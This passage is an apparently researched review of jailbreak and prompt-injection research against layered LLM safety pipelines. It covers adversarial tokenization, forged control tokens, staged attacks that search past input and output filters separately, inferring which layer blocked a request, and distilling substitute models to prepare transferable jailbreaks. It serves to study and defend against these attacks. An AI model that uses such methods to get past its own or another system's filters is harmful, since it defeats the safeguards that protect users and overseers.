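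A tokenizer normally splits a text in only one way, although many others are possible. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer splits into "p" and "enguin", even though its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin". Models learn almost entirely from the standard split. To test whether models can process other splits, the researchers asked three small models 15 multiple-choice questions in many different splits. Accuracy fell gradually as the splits moved further from the standard one, so a moderately unusual split still carried most of the meaning.

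The researchers then searched for splits of harmful requests that made a chat model more likely to comply, and gave the same splits to two safety classifiers. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Llama Guard's miss rate rose from 3% to 16%, and ShieldGemma's rose from 53% to 63%. They chose the splits only for their effect on the chat models, so an attack that also targeted the classifiers might do better.

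Each classifier used the same tokenizer as one of the chat models and received the same unusual tokens, so the classifiers' misses are closer to a shared weakness than to a mismatch. The models themselves do seem to have a mismatch between their general training and their refusal training. Llama 3 averaged 0.02 with standard splits and 0.28 with unusual ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully it answered the AdvBench requests. Geh and colleagues suggest that general training covers so much text that models learn what many different splits mean, whereas the much smaller amount of safety training mainly affects the standard split.

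This attack is easier to stop than one that alters characters. The attacker has to supply tokens directly, so a service that accepts only text and does its own tokenization prevents it. Converting the tokens back to text and splitting it into tokens again also works in most cases, but it can lose information because different tokens sometimes represent the same text, as happens with 8,381 pairs in the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2. Neither remedy protects a model that attackers run on their own computers, but there they can also switch off any filter.

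### Giving every layer the same text

The natural defense against altered characters is to normalize the text, or convert it to a standard form, before any layer processes it. The wrapper could replace look-alike letters with ordinary ones and delete invisible characters. The model must also receive the normalized text, because otherwise it and the filter would again process different messages.

Normalization can remove meaning, because unusual characters are sometimes the point of a message. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) measured that loss for a related problem. Chat models receive the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the results from other programs as one sequence, in which special control tokens mark where each part begins. In openly published models, the text that produces these tokens is public. If a user's message or a retrieved document contains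 that text, the tokenizer may turn it into a real control token. The model may then read what follows as a new message from someone else, even though the wrapper passed it along as ordinary content.

All 256 tokenizers in the researchers' audit had this weakness. The setting that developers usually recommend as a fix left 57% of them exposed. This was mainly because it missed the markers around tool results, the text that other programs return to the model. An operator can instead strip the markers from messages, mask them with a placeholder or disguise them with look-alike characters. All three methods stopped forged control tokens, but they damaged messages where the markers mattered, such as a programmer's question about them. On 200 such tasks, models scored 2% after stripping, 23% after masking and 24% after disguising.

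Yang and colleagues propose processing message text with a version of the tokenizer that cannot produce control tokens, while the wrapper inserts the real ones directly. The message reaches the model unchanged. On the same 200 tasks, the models scored 60%, compared with 9% without any defense, and their accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed at about 89%.

The effect on attacks was mixed. With only a basic instruction from the operator, the results were:

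| What the attacker forged | Success with no defense | Success with the new tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| A tool result | 33% | 7% |
| A user message | 99.9% | 93% |
| An operator's instruction | 47% | 68% |

The defense helped most with tool results, although these figures cover only two models and nearly all of the drop in attack success came from one. Forged operator instructions succeeded more often. The researchers explain that the forged text now stays inside the user's message, where some models still follow it because it looks like a boundary. The new tokenizer helped more when the operator also told the models to treat user messages as data. On two of the models, the success rate of forged user messages then fell from about 99% to 50% and 23%.

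A tokenizer can thus guarantee that a message contains no real control tokens, but not how the model will interpret text that resembles them. Rewriting also has a worst-case limit. Ball and colleagues prove that if a watermark (a hidden signal in a text's wording) can survive a certain class of edits, an attacker can hide harmful prompts that survive the same edits. As in their main theorem, the proof constructs a special model.

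### Detecting disguised text, or decoding it

A filter may not need to understand disguised text if it can detect the disguise. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses the fact that encoded text contains few common words, so a tokenizer breaks it into many short tokens. In the paper's example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in plain English (4.8 characters per token) and 294 in a simple cipher (2.1 characters per token). The filter flags any text whose average falls below a threshold, which adds almost no delay because the text has to be tokenized anyway.

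Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts, encoded each in five ways, and tested four tokenizers. Their method separated plain from encoded prompts with at least 99.7% accuracy. Like encoded text, ordinary Chinese and Arabic produce few characters per token, so the researchers added a second tokenizer to recognize such scripts.

Real traffic would be harder to filter, because most users write plainly, whereas five out of six prompts in this test were encoded. If one prompt in 1,000 is encoded and the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, about five out of every six flagged prompts are ordinary. Encoded text can also be harmless, as when a programmer asks for help with a data file. The main results tested fixed encodings rather than an attacker who knows about the threshold and looks for a disguise made of common words. The disguised prompts in Ball and colleagues' proof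 would pass this check, because their wording follows the same pattern as innocent prompts.

Another option is to give the filter enough computing power to decode the text itself. In tests of 14 filters, Fairoze and colleagues found that most specialized classifiers took between 5 and 277 milliseconds per prompt and missed at least one kind of disguised attack. DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before it answers, detected every kind tested but took about 3.5 seconds on average, a delay users would notice on every message. A moderate increase in computation was not enough for one filter with 8 billion parameters. Its reasoning mode took 579 milliseconds, compared with 68 in its fast mode, and still missed the attacks designed to exploit limited computing power.

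An operator could save time by running the slow filter only on prompts that a token count or another quick test flags as unusual. But any disguised prompt that the test doesn't flag would skip the slow filter.

The model can also do the decoding if a filter checks the result before the model acts on it. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) recommends treating all decoded text as untrusted until a layer has classified it again. The filter then doesn't need to decode anything, but the pipeline has to make the model stop after decoding and pass the text to the filter. Nobody has yet tested the design Schwarz describes for these controls. An output filter is a simpler second check when the model answers in plain language, but it can misjudge the answer if it lacks the prompt's context.

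## Experiments that attack whole pipelines

A disguised prompt that gets past an input filter can still fail, because the model may refuse or an output filter may block the answer. Researchers therefore attack the assembled pipeline and judge its final output to find out how often every layer fails on the same request.

### Ready-made attacks

McKenzie and colleagues built six pipelines around one model, Qwen3-14B. Each pipeline used a different filter model, which checked both the prompts and the answers. Four of the filters were built as safety classifiers: WildGuard, ShieldGemma and two versions of Llama Guard. The other two were general-purpose models, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, which the researchers gave written instructions and a few examples before asking whether each text was harmful.

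To keep each pipeline within the 15% refusal rate, the researchers ran 4,000 harmless queries through it and chose thresholds that split the refusals about evenly between the input and output filters. Their main test set was ClearHarm, a collection of requests about weapons. Complying with any of these requests would require giving information that could cause severe harm. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o, an OpenAI model acting as judge, gave the answer top marks for being both convincing and specific.

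The researchers first tried three published attacks that take no account of filters. They made many attempts at each request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. The success rates on ClearHarm were:

| Filter in the pipeline | Persuasive rephrasing | Rewriting inside another task | Random character changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 62% |
| WildGuard | 64% | 100% | 4% |
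| Llama Guard 4 | 84% | 28% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 42% | 3% |
| ShieldGemma | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3 with examples | 1% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 with examples | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Rewriting succeeded on every request against the WildGuard pipeline but on almost none against ShieldGemma. Plain Gemma 2 with a page or two of instructions did better than ShieldGemma, which Google had made by training Gemma 2 further on safety data.

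The zeros in the last row depend partly on the test set. On StrongREJECT, a broader collection of 313 harmful requests, persuasive rephrasing got 12% of the requests past the Gemma 2 pipeline. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that many of those requests also have legitimate uses, so an attacker can make both the question and the answer look harmless, which is harder to do with a request for a weapon.

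Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They tested 13 guardrail set-ups one at a time against nine attacks. With no guardrail, the attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time on average. The best set-up, an input filter called GuardReasoner that reasons step by step before deciding, reduced this to 13.5%. It was also among the slowest and used the most memory.

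These averages include the model's own refusals. GuardReasoner let 28% of the attacks through, and the model gave a harmful answer to only about half of those. Another filter, Meta's Prompt Guard, let 60% through, but only 16% succeeded, because the model refused most of the attacks that the filter missed.

One guardrail, SmoothLLM, made the pipeline less safe. It sends the model several randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the answers. SmoothLLM raised the average attack success rate to 30.3%, mostly because of a single attack that spreads a harmful request over several messages. That attack succeeded 23% of the time against the bare model and 89% of the time with SmoothLLM. Wang and colleagues don't explain this result in detail, but the alterations may have interfered with the model's refusal training, since the model no longer received the original wording. Testing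 SmoothLLM and the model separately would not have revealed the problem.

### Filters that disagree about the same attack

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, compared filters on a larger scale. They merged five collections of harmful prompts, removed near-duplicates and kept 417. They paired each one with a harmless prompt on the same subject. For example, they paired a request for bomb-making instructions with a request for the history of bomb technology. They then ran ten published attacks on seven models and checked the prompts and answers with six filters.

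The table gives the share of attacks that passed each filter at every stage where it was used, for three combinations of attack and model. The first attack uses one language model to search for prompts that work on Qwen2.5-7B. The second disguises a harmful request as a programming task for GPT-4 Turbo. The third leads GPT-4o towards the harmful request over a conversation.

| Filter | Automated search | Programming task | Gradual conversation |
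|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 28% | 47% | 23% |
| Llama Guard | 9% | 21% | 4% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 54% | 0% | 48% |
| GradSafe | 13% | 100% | 3% |
| OpenAI's o3, asked to judge | 1% | 1% | 1% |

GradSafe missed every programming-task attack, and InjecGuard caught them all. GradSafe missed 3% of the gradual-conversation attacks, while InjecGuard missed 48%. InjecGuard is a trained text classifier, whereas GradSafe checks a model's gradients for the pattern that harmful prompts usually produce. These gradients measure how the model's parameters would need to change to make a compliant answer more likely.

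These percentages include attempts that the model refused, so they are not attack success rates, and a high pass rate can partly reflect refusals. Without any filter, the programming-task attack succeeded on only 54% of the prompts.

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tested. Prompt Guard contributes to that result, but it also flagged every harmless prompt in their test, so its detections are weak evidence that it can recognize attacks. The conclusion doesn't depend on Prompt Guard alone, because o3 also caught about 99% of the attacks in the table. o3 wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless prompts, and it took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per exchange. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 6% and took about 0.03 seconds. The harmless prompts were on sensitive subjects, so o3 and Llama Guard would probably raise fewer false alarms in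 ordinary use.

Prompt Guard behaved very differently in tests by Wang and colleagues, where it missed 94% of the prompts from the same automated search method and had one of the lower false-alarm rates. The search produced different prompts for each model, but that can hardly explain a change from 94% to zero. A likelier cause is how the researchers interpreted the filter's output. Prompt Guard has separate labels for jailbreaks and prompt injections, and counting both as detections will produce many more detections than counting only jailbreaks. Neither study settles whether this is the cause. An operator who installs the filter would also have to choose which labels to count, and the wrong choice could block nearly everyone or let most attacks through.

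### An attack built one layer at a time

The Gemma 2 pipeline had blocked every ready-made attack on ClearHarm. To find out whether the pipeline was that strong or the attacks had not been designed for it, McKenzie and colleagues developed STACK (short for "staged attack"), which works on the layers separately and then combines the results.

The attacker uses an automated search to find two pieces of text, one that makes harmful requests seem harmless to the input filter and one that makes harmful answers seem harmless to the output filter. The search makes small changes to each piece and keeps those that the filter passes most often. Each piece has to work on many requests so that the attacker can reuse it. An ordinary jailbreak, in this case the persuasive rephrasing, gets the model to answer, and the attacker also gets the model to include the second piece in its answer.

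McKenzie and colleagues give the filter scores for three versions of one weapons request.

| Version of the request | Input filter, threshold 0.047 | What the model does | Output filter, threshold 0.011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0000, blocked | Refuses | 0.0007, passed |
| Persuasive rephrasing | 0.9998, blocked | Answers | 0.9964, blocked |
| Staged attack | 0.0141, passed | Answers | 0.0019, passed |

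The rephrasing worked on the model but barely changed the input filter's score. In this case, fooling the model and fooling the filters took different methods, which is why layering them worked so well against an attack aimed only at the model. The staged attack used a separate method for each layer.

The attack succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests, using up to 40 rephrasings of each. This was the best of four finished versions. The other three did less well, even though their parts had each worked separately. The search took 507 hours of computing on a high-end chip, which the researchers price at about $1,000, excluding the considerable cost of their earlier trials. They also ran the attack on three other models and on StrongREJECT, where its lowest success rate was above 30%.

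Without filters, persuasive rephrasing alone had succeeded on 99% of the requests. The staged attack did worse on the same unprotected model, because the added text distracted the model and made some answers vague or irrelevant. The best version of the staged attack succeeded almost as often against the full pipeline as against the unprotected model. The filters were stopping few of the answers by then, and most of the attack's remaining failures came from the model.

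The filters therefore still protected the system indirectly, because the text the attacker had to add made the model less useful. That protection may not last. McKenzie and colleagues developed the parts of the attack mostly in isolation, and they point out that a later version could search for text that fools the filters without distracting the model.

### Why it helps to know which layer blocked a request

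For the 71% result, the attacker couldn't see any filter's score but could tell whether the input filter, the model or the output filter had stopped a request. This makes the search much easier. Suppose that one candidate text in 100 gets past the input filter and, independently, one in 100 gets past the output filter. An attacker who can tell the layers apart needs about 100 attempts to find a text for the first filter, then keeps that text and needs about 100 more for the second. An attacker who learns only that the pipeline blocked the request has to find both texts at once, which takes about 10,000 attempts.

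Real searches aren't pure guessing, but they depend on the same kind of partial success, because the attacker has to see that one change helped before building on it. If every blocked request looks the same, the attacker can't distinguish a text that got past the input filter and failed at the output filter from one that was stopped by the input filter.

McKenzie and colleagues found that commercial systems also revealed this information. The API for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 showed when a classifier had blocked a request. With OpenAI's GPT-5, an attacker could infer which layer had blocked a request by comparing how the system reacted to successive queries. The researchers adapted the staged approach to each system and obtained harmful answers from both.

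In the work on Opus 4, automated search failed on its own because the input filter blocked every candidate and left the search no partial success to improve on. It became useful only after the researchers had found a partial weakness by hand. Anthropic had approved the experiments, and the researchers say the volume of harmful queries would otherwise have led the company to ban their account. Their own test pipeline had no such monitoring, so the 71% doesn't account for the chance that a provider notices the search and stops it.

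### Preparing the attack on a substitute

An attacker can avoid much of that risk by developing the attack on a different pipeline. In a second experiment, McKenzie and colleagues built their own pipeline, whose filters were Qwen3 models with very simple instructions, and prepared the attack there. They had full access to these filters, including their exact scores. They then used the resulting texts against the Gemma 2 pipeline, and 33% of the ClearHarm requests succeeded. The search took 15 hours of computing and cost about $30.

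An attack can transfer in this way when two filters share weaknesses. Such an attack is also harder for a provider to notice, because the real system receives only the final attempts, up to 40 per request, and none of the long search before them.

Two details make the 33% less threatening. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues picked the most promising texts by testing them on each of the target's filters separately, which an outsider normally couldn't do. They believe an attacker could instead compare finished combinations on the whole pipeline, but they didn't test this. The text that fooled the output filter also had to come at the end of the answer. A filter that checks the answer as it streams would reach the harmful part first, so they expect it to stop this version of the attack.

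Other features of the test favored the attacker. The filters were probably much smaller than commercial ones, and McKenzie and colleagues hadn't trained them on the large sets of artificial examples that Anthropic uses for its classifiers. But the 15% refusal rate favored the defender. The results show that a pipeline can block every ready-made attack and still be weak, but they don't predict the success rate against any particular product.

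### Why the studies seem to disagree

Xin and colleagues describe filters as currently winning against jailbreaks, while McKenzie and colleagues got most of their requests past a pipeline with a perfect record. But on ready-made attacks, both studies found that some filters stop nearly everything and others miss a great deal.

Part of the apparent conflict lies in the phrase "at least one filter". Let $m(f,a)$ be the share of attack $a$ that passes filter $f$. Xin and colleagues look at each attack and ask how well the best filter for that attack performs. The worst case is then

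$$\max_a \min_f m(f,a).$$

An operator has to choose a filter before knowing which attack will come, and the attacker can then pick whatever works best against it. If the operator chooses as well as possible, the worst case is

$$\min_f \max_a m(f,a),$$

which can never be smaller than the first quantity and is often much larger. Take only GradSafe and InjecGuard and the three attacks in the table above. For each attack, the better of the two filters misses at most 13%. But an operator who commits to GradSafe faces an attack that passes 100% of the time, and one who commits to InjecGuard faces an attack that passes 54% of the time.

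The operator could run both GradSafe and InjecGuard. An attack would then have to pass both filters, so no more than 13% of any of these three attacks would get through. However, the system would also refuse more harmless prompts. In the tests by Xin and colleagues, GradSafe wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless prompts and InjecGuard 6%, so together they would flag between 12% and 18%. GradSafe also took about 40 seconds per prompt, which is too slow for a live conversation.

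The results also conflict because most of the attacks in the study by Xin and colleagues did not account for the filter. The researchers ran one small test of an adaptive attack, using the automated search against Mistral-7B protected by OpenAI's moderation service. In the standard version, the search stopped once the model gave a harmful answer, whether or not the filter would block it. This succeeded 28.4% of the time with the filter in place. In the adaptive version, the search continued until an answer also passed the filter, and the success rate rose to 88.3%. Without a filter, it was 97.6%.

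Xin and colleagues emphasize that even the adaptive attack fell short of the unfiltered rate and needed more work. The extra work was modest, with the average number of search rounds rising from 2.0 to 3.4. The filter prevented about 69 successes per 100 attempts when the attacker ignored it, but about 9 when the attacker took it into account. The experiment covered only one filter and one fairly weak model, but its results point in the same direction as those of the staged attack.

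The survey by Wang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack in which several AI agents cooperate to plan a conversation and revise it as they go. The attack succeeded 91% of the time against the model with no guardrail and 92% of the time with GuardReasoner's input filter. The same filter cut the average success rate of the other eight attacks from about 15% to under 4%. The multi-agent attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time against 11 of the 13 guardrail set-ups.

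The agents seem to have defeated most of the guardrails because they could both adapt their prompts to the system they faced and spread a request over a conversation. Two other attacks in the survey also adapted, but they used a single prompt, and GuardReasoner held them to success rates of 3% and 1%. A fixed attack of several messages succeeded only 14% of the time against the same filter.

### Advice to developers, and what providers have done

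McKenzie and colleagues recommend making every refusal look the same, whichever layer caused it. For example, when a filter blocks a request, the pipeline could have the protected model write a refusal in its usual style. They also recommend removing timing clues by sending each request through all the layers, even if an early one flags it.

That second measure takes extra time. Wang and colleagues found that several input filters added almost no delay on average, and that some saved time because a blocked request never reached the model. A pipeline that always runs every layer gives up this saving. The extra time should be small if few requests trigger a filter, but it grows during an attack that sends harmful prompts in bulk.

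To make transfer harder, McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to publish their filters or closely related models, and not to let customers query the filters as a separate service. Developers should also make their filters different from models an attacker could practice on, by training them on private data or starting from an unpublished model. Smaller companies may find this difficult, because the ready-made filters they can afford are mostly public.

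The transfer experiment comes closest in the study to testing this advice. It gives a rough idea of how often attacks succeed when the attacker can't search the target layer by layer but can still practice on a different public model. Success fell from 71% to 33%, but the two attacks also differed in other ways, so the drop doesn't measure the benefit of hiding the layers.

After McKenzie and colleagues reported their findings, Anthropic and OpenAI accepted that the answers were harmful and fixed some of the weaknesses. McKenzie and colleagues don't say whether either company also began to hide which layer had blocked a request. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic later did the opposite in one respect by telling users when a classifier had diverted their request.

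An attacker who sees such a notice learns that a classifier has intervened, which is the kind of clue the advice is meant to remove. But the notice also helps other users. Without it, a biologist whose harmless question triggers the classifier would unknowingly receive a different model's answer and could not report the mistake. Whether the notice is worth the risk depends on how well the provider's other measures, such as account bans, limit repeated searching.

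### Inferring the layers from outside

Uniform refusals would also make a pipeline harder for independent researchers to study. They already have to guess at the layers of commercial systems. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) did this for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*. They proposed that safety checks happen at four checkpoints, which examine the request's wording, the request's purpose, the answer's wording and the answer's purpose. They wrote 13 techniques, each intended to get past one checkpoint, and applied them to 81 harmful requests. Including the plain requests, they ran 3,312 tests.

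A language model graded each answer from 0, a full refusal, to 3, full compliance. Counting only full compliance, the attacks succeeded 22.6% of the time. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju argue that this misses answers that refuse in part but still give useful details, so they also calculated a weighted rate. It counts grade 1 as a third of a success and grade 2 as two-thirds. About 41.7% of the answers received grade 2 and 7.0% grade 1, which gives

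$$0.226 + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.417) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.070) \approx 0.527.$$

The weighted rate of 52.7% is thus an average severity and doesn't mean that more than half the attacks succeeded. Almost all of the difference comes from grade 2, which covers answers with most of the requested information. It is uncertain how much those answers would help someone cause harm. The grader was given the general category of harm but not the original request, so it couldn't check whether an answer fulfilled it. McKenzie and colleagues gave their judge the original request and counted only the most convincing and specific answers as successes, so their rates aren't comparable with the weighted ones.

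The weighted rates differed greatly by checkpoint:

| Checkpoint targeted | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain request | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Wording of the request | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Purpose of the request | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Wording of the answer | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Purpose of the answer | 82% | 80% | 78% |

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that the checks on answers are the weakest part of these systems, but their experiment can't establish this because the techniques aimed at the answer also gave the request a respectable purpose. The success rates therefore combine the effects of both changes. The researchers acknowledge this overlap, and they describe the four checkpoints as a useful abstraction rather than a claim about how the systems are built. A harmful answer shows that the whole pipeline failed on that request, but not whether an output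 filter examined the answer and passed it, or whether the provider ran one at all.

Several of the techniques aimed at purpose turned a harmful request into a question about preventing or detecting the same harm. A good answer is useful to defenders but may also contain details that an attacker could use. McKenzie and colleagues noticed the same ambiguity in StrongREJECT and tried to avoid it with ClearHarm. Some of the high rates in the table may reflect disagreement about what a model should answer, which better filters would not resolve.

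The grading also has weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers and was one of the three systems under test, though it agreed with human graders on 91 of 100 answers. When the researchers repeated 309 of the tests ten times each, about half received the same grade every time and another 43% varied by one grade. They describe this as stable, but a change from grade 2 to grade 3 turns a failure into a success in the binary count.

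The finding about wording is more robust, because it compares a disguised request with the same request in plain form. Replacing letters with similar symbols, or splitting the request into pieces, made all three systems less likely to comply. For Gemini, the weighted rate fell from 21% to about 15%. Some of Claude's refusals mentioned the attempt to split up the request, so the model had evidently recognized it. Hackett and colleagues had found that altered characters got many attacks past small filters. With a more capable model, the same kind of disguise can draw attention to the request, so a disguise that gets an attack past the filter may make the model behind it more likely to refuse.

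## Studies of jailbreaks that transfer between models

An attacker has less work if one prompt gets past every layer. Transfer studies help estimate how likely that is. They take jailbreaks that succeeded on one model and try them unchanged on another. If most still work, the two models share weaknesses, and layers built from similar models may share them too. If few work, an attacker has to handle each layer separately, as McKenzie and colleagues did in their staged attack.

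The transfer rate is also part of the joint-failure calculation, because

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses}).$$

The last factor is the transfer rate from the first layer to the second. If the layers failed independently, this rate would equal the second layer's ordinary miss rate. A transfer rate of 30% is therefore evidence of a shared weakness if the second layer usually misses 5% of attacks, but not if it usually misses 30%.

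### From gibberish to ordinary language

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues ran an automated search on open models, whose weights anyone can download. They found short, nearly gibberish strings that made a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request, and some of these suffixes also worked on commercial models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) puts the effect at around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. Later tests found less transfer. *Jailbreak steering generalization*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that existing suffixes succeeded only about 3% of the time on the open model Vicuna-13B, and attributes this to not optimizing them again for the model and the request. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested five older open models and found that suffixes developed on one model worked on another 4.5% of the time on average. They worked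 only 8.4% of the time on the model they were developed on, so the attack was weak even before transfer. In CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026), Matt Fredrikson, one of Zou's co-authors, discussed jailbreaks that transferred directly from small open models to frontier systems, but his account doesn't measure how often such attacks work.

Jailbreaks in ordinary language seem to transfer between models better than gibberish ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares gibberish suffixes with prompts that a second language model wrote and revised. Of the attacks developed on Vicuna, the readable prompts transferred better to every model except GPT-3.5. The paper suggests that this is because developers train their models on similar text, so a prompt that works through its meaning can exploit similar weaknesses in many of them.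 In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025), a persona, or character description, developed on GPT-4o-mini also transferred, cutting refusals by 70% on GPT-4o and by 50% on a Qwen model from a different company.

### Predicting transfer from strength and similarity

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested whether jailbreak transfer can be predicted. It covered 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Applying 33 kinds of jailbreak to the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT gave 10,329 prompts. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

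A jailbreak's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores. The researchers counted it as successful if the highest of the ten was at least 0.5. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores included both 0 and 1, so a single test could have missed that the jailbreak can work.

To measure how similar two models were, Angell and colleagues gave both of them 10,000 harmless instructions, so that refusal training would not affect the comparison. They recorded each model's activations about four-fifths of the way through its processing. For every instruction, they then listed the 100 others with the closest activations. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of all such links in the two models, then

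$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}.$$

With three neighbors instead of 100, one model might place a question about trifle closest to questions about custard, tiramisu and sponge cake, while another places it closest to questions about custard, tiramisu and jelly. The two lists contain four different neighbors and share two of them, so the similarity for this question is 0.5.

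The researchers then asked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They used a measure called AUROC, which compares a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target model with a randomly chosen one that failed. AUROC is the chance that the successful prompt was the stronger of the two on the source model. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

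No very similar pair of models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one, so low similarity did not guarantee that an attacker would need new jailbreaks. Similarity and AUROC were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

However, AUROC measures how predictable transfer is, not how common it is. Suppose only ten of the 10,329 prompts succeed on a well-protected target, and these are the ten strongest on the source. AUROC is then 1, even though all the other strong jailbreaks fail. For someone choosing layers, the result means that similar models tend to be most vulnerable to the same prompts. How many prompts get through also depends on how strong each layer is.

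*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), the published version of the study, adds that persona jailbreaks transferred far more often than prompts in cipher. Angell and colleagues attribute this to ciphers exploiting quirks of individual models. Differences in ability may also contribute, since a model that can't decode a cipher can't follow the request inside it. A cipher that transfers poorly between models could therefore still work well against a capable model behind a small filter, because the filter may be unable to decode it.

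### Training an imitator on harmless answers

Angell and colleagues next tried to make one model more similar to another through distillation, training a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher". The teacher represented the system under attack, and the student represented a copy that the attacker controls.

Each of the three teacher-student pairs combined two model families. The student trained on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. It also trained on 5,120 of its own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them. The teacher never received a harmful request during this stage, so a provider watching for such requests would have noticed nothing.

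Similarity rose quickly and then leveled off. It rose most between a Gemma teacher and a Qwen student, from 0.28 to 0.42. This means the two models shared an average of about 59 of 100 neighbors per instruction, up from about 44. Distillation between two models of the same family changed almost nothing, perhaps because such models are already so similar.

Transfer to the teacher also increased in all three pairs. In one test with the existing StrongREJECT jailbreaks, those that were strong on the student were now more often the ones that worked on the teacher. Neither the prompts nor the teacher had changed, so the improvement came from better selection rather than more effective prompts. An attacker could use such a student to sort a large collection of jailbreaks in private and send only the most promising ones to the real system.

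In the other test, the researchers optimized new suffixes against each student before and after distillation. The suffixes made after distillation worked better on the teachers, so distilling a model also helps an attacker create new attacks on it. This gives providers another reason to limit distillation, even when every question and answer is harmless.

The evidence that similarity itself causes the transfer is weaker. Distillation changes many other things about a student model, and gains in transfer did not closely track gains in similarity during training. The experiment covered only three pairs of models, one training set-up and one method of creating new attacks.

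*AnchorRep* describes a defense that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful requests away from those of other models. With the defense, suffixes optimized on other models succeeded 1.9% of the time on average, down from 4.5%. The success rate of suffixes optimized on the target itself also fell, from 8.4% to 5.8%, so some of the benefit may come from general resistance to these attacks. Transfer rose slightly on one of the five models.

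### Why text transfers better than changes inside a model

Gupta and colleagues distinguish attacks on a model's input data from attacks on its internal representations. They start with a simple network that computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of numbers that represents the input $x$, and the weights $w$ convert that list into an output. A second network uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any altered input that fools one will also fool the other.

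Now suppose an attacker adds a list of numbers $\delta$ directly to the representation. The output changes as follows:

$$\text{first network: } w \cdot \delta \qquad\qquad \text{second network: } w \cdot (Q\delta).$$

With $w = (1,0)$ and $\delta = (1,0)$, the first network's output rises by 1. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, $Q\delta$ is $(0,1)$ and the second network's output doesn't change. For a random rotation of a representation with $H$ numbers, the effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{H}$. The standard deviation is about 1.6% when $H = 4{,}096$, a typical size for a model with 8 billion parameters.

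The researchers acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they also ran experiments. For language models, they optimized 80 lists of numbers that are fed directly into the model in place of words. These worked to varying degrees on the original model but rarely made other models more harmful. The attack's success varied a lot between repeated runs, which weakens the comparison.

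Text suffixes did transfer, though unevenly. Gupta and colleagues took 16 models that accept both text and images, optimized suffixes on two at a time, and tested them on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100% and tended to be higher on models built on the same underlying language model.

Attacks on representations transferred consistently in one case, between versions of the same model. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved versions during training. Many of the attacks worked as well on these related versions as on the version they were developed on. On a measure of how closely two models' representations align, with a maximum of 1, pairs of related versions scored above 0.9 and pairs of independently developed models scored below 0.05.

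This can be reconciled with the finding by Angell and colleagues that text jailbreaks transfer because of shared representations. Their measure of similarity uses only which instructions lie close together in a model's representations, and rotating the representations doesn't change that. A network and its rotated copy would therefore count as identical by this measure. They would share every text jailbreak but respond differently to the same internal change.

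Users of a commercial service can't directly change a model's internal representations, but many can upload images. The models that Gupta and colleagues tested convert images into internal representations with a component trained for that model. Changing an image therefore acts much like changing the representation, which could explain why two earlier studies failed to transfer image jailbreaks. A later summary of the work, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, proposes that such unaligned connections between components are a natural defense. That would be a reason to give an image filter a different image-reading component from the model's. The defense would be weaker against an attacker who can optimize an image against both the filter and the model.

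### Transfer rates in public competitions

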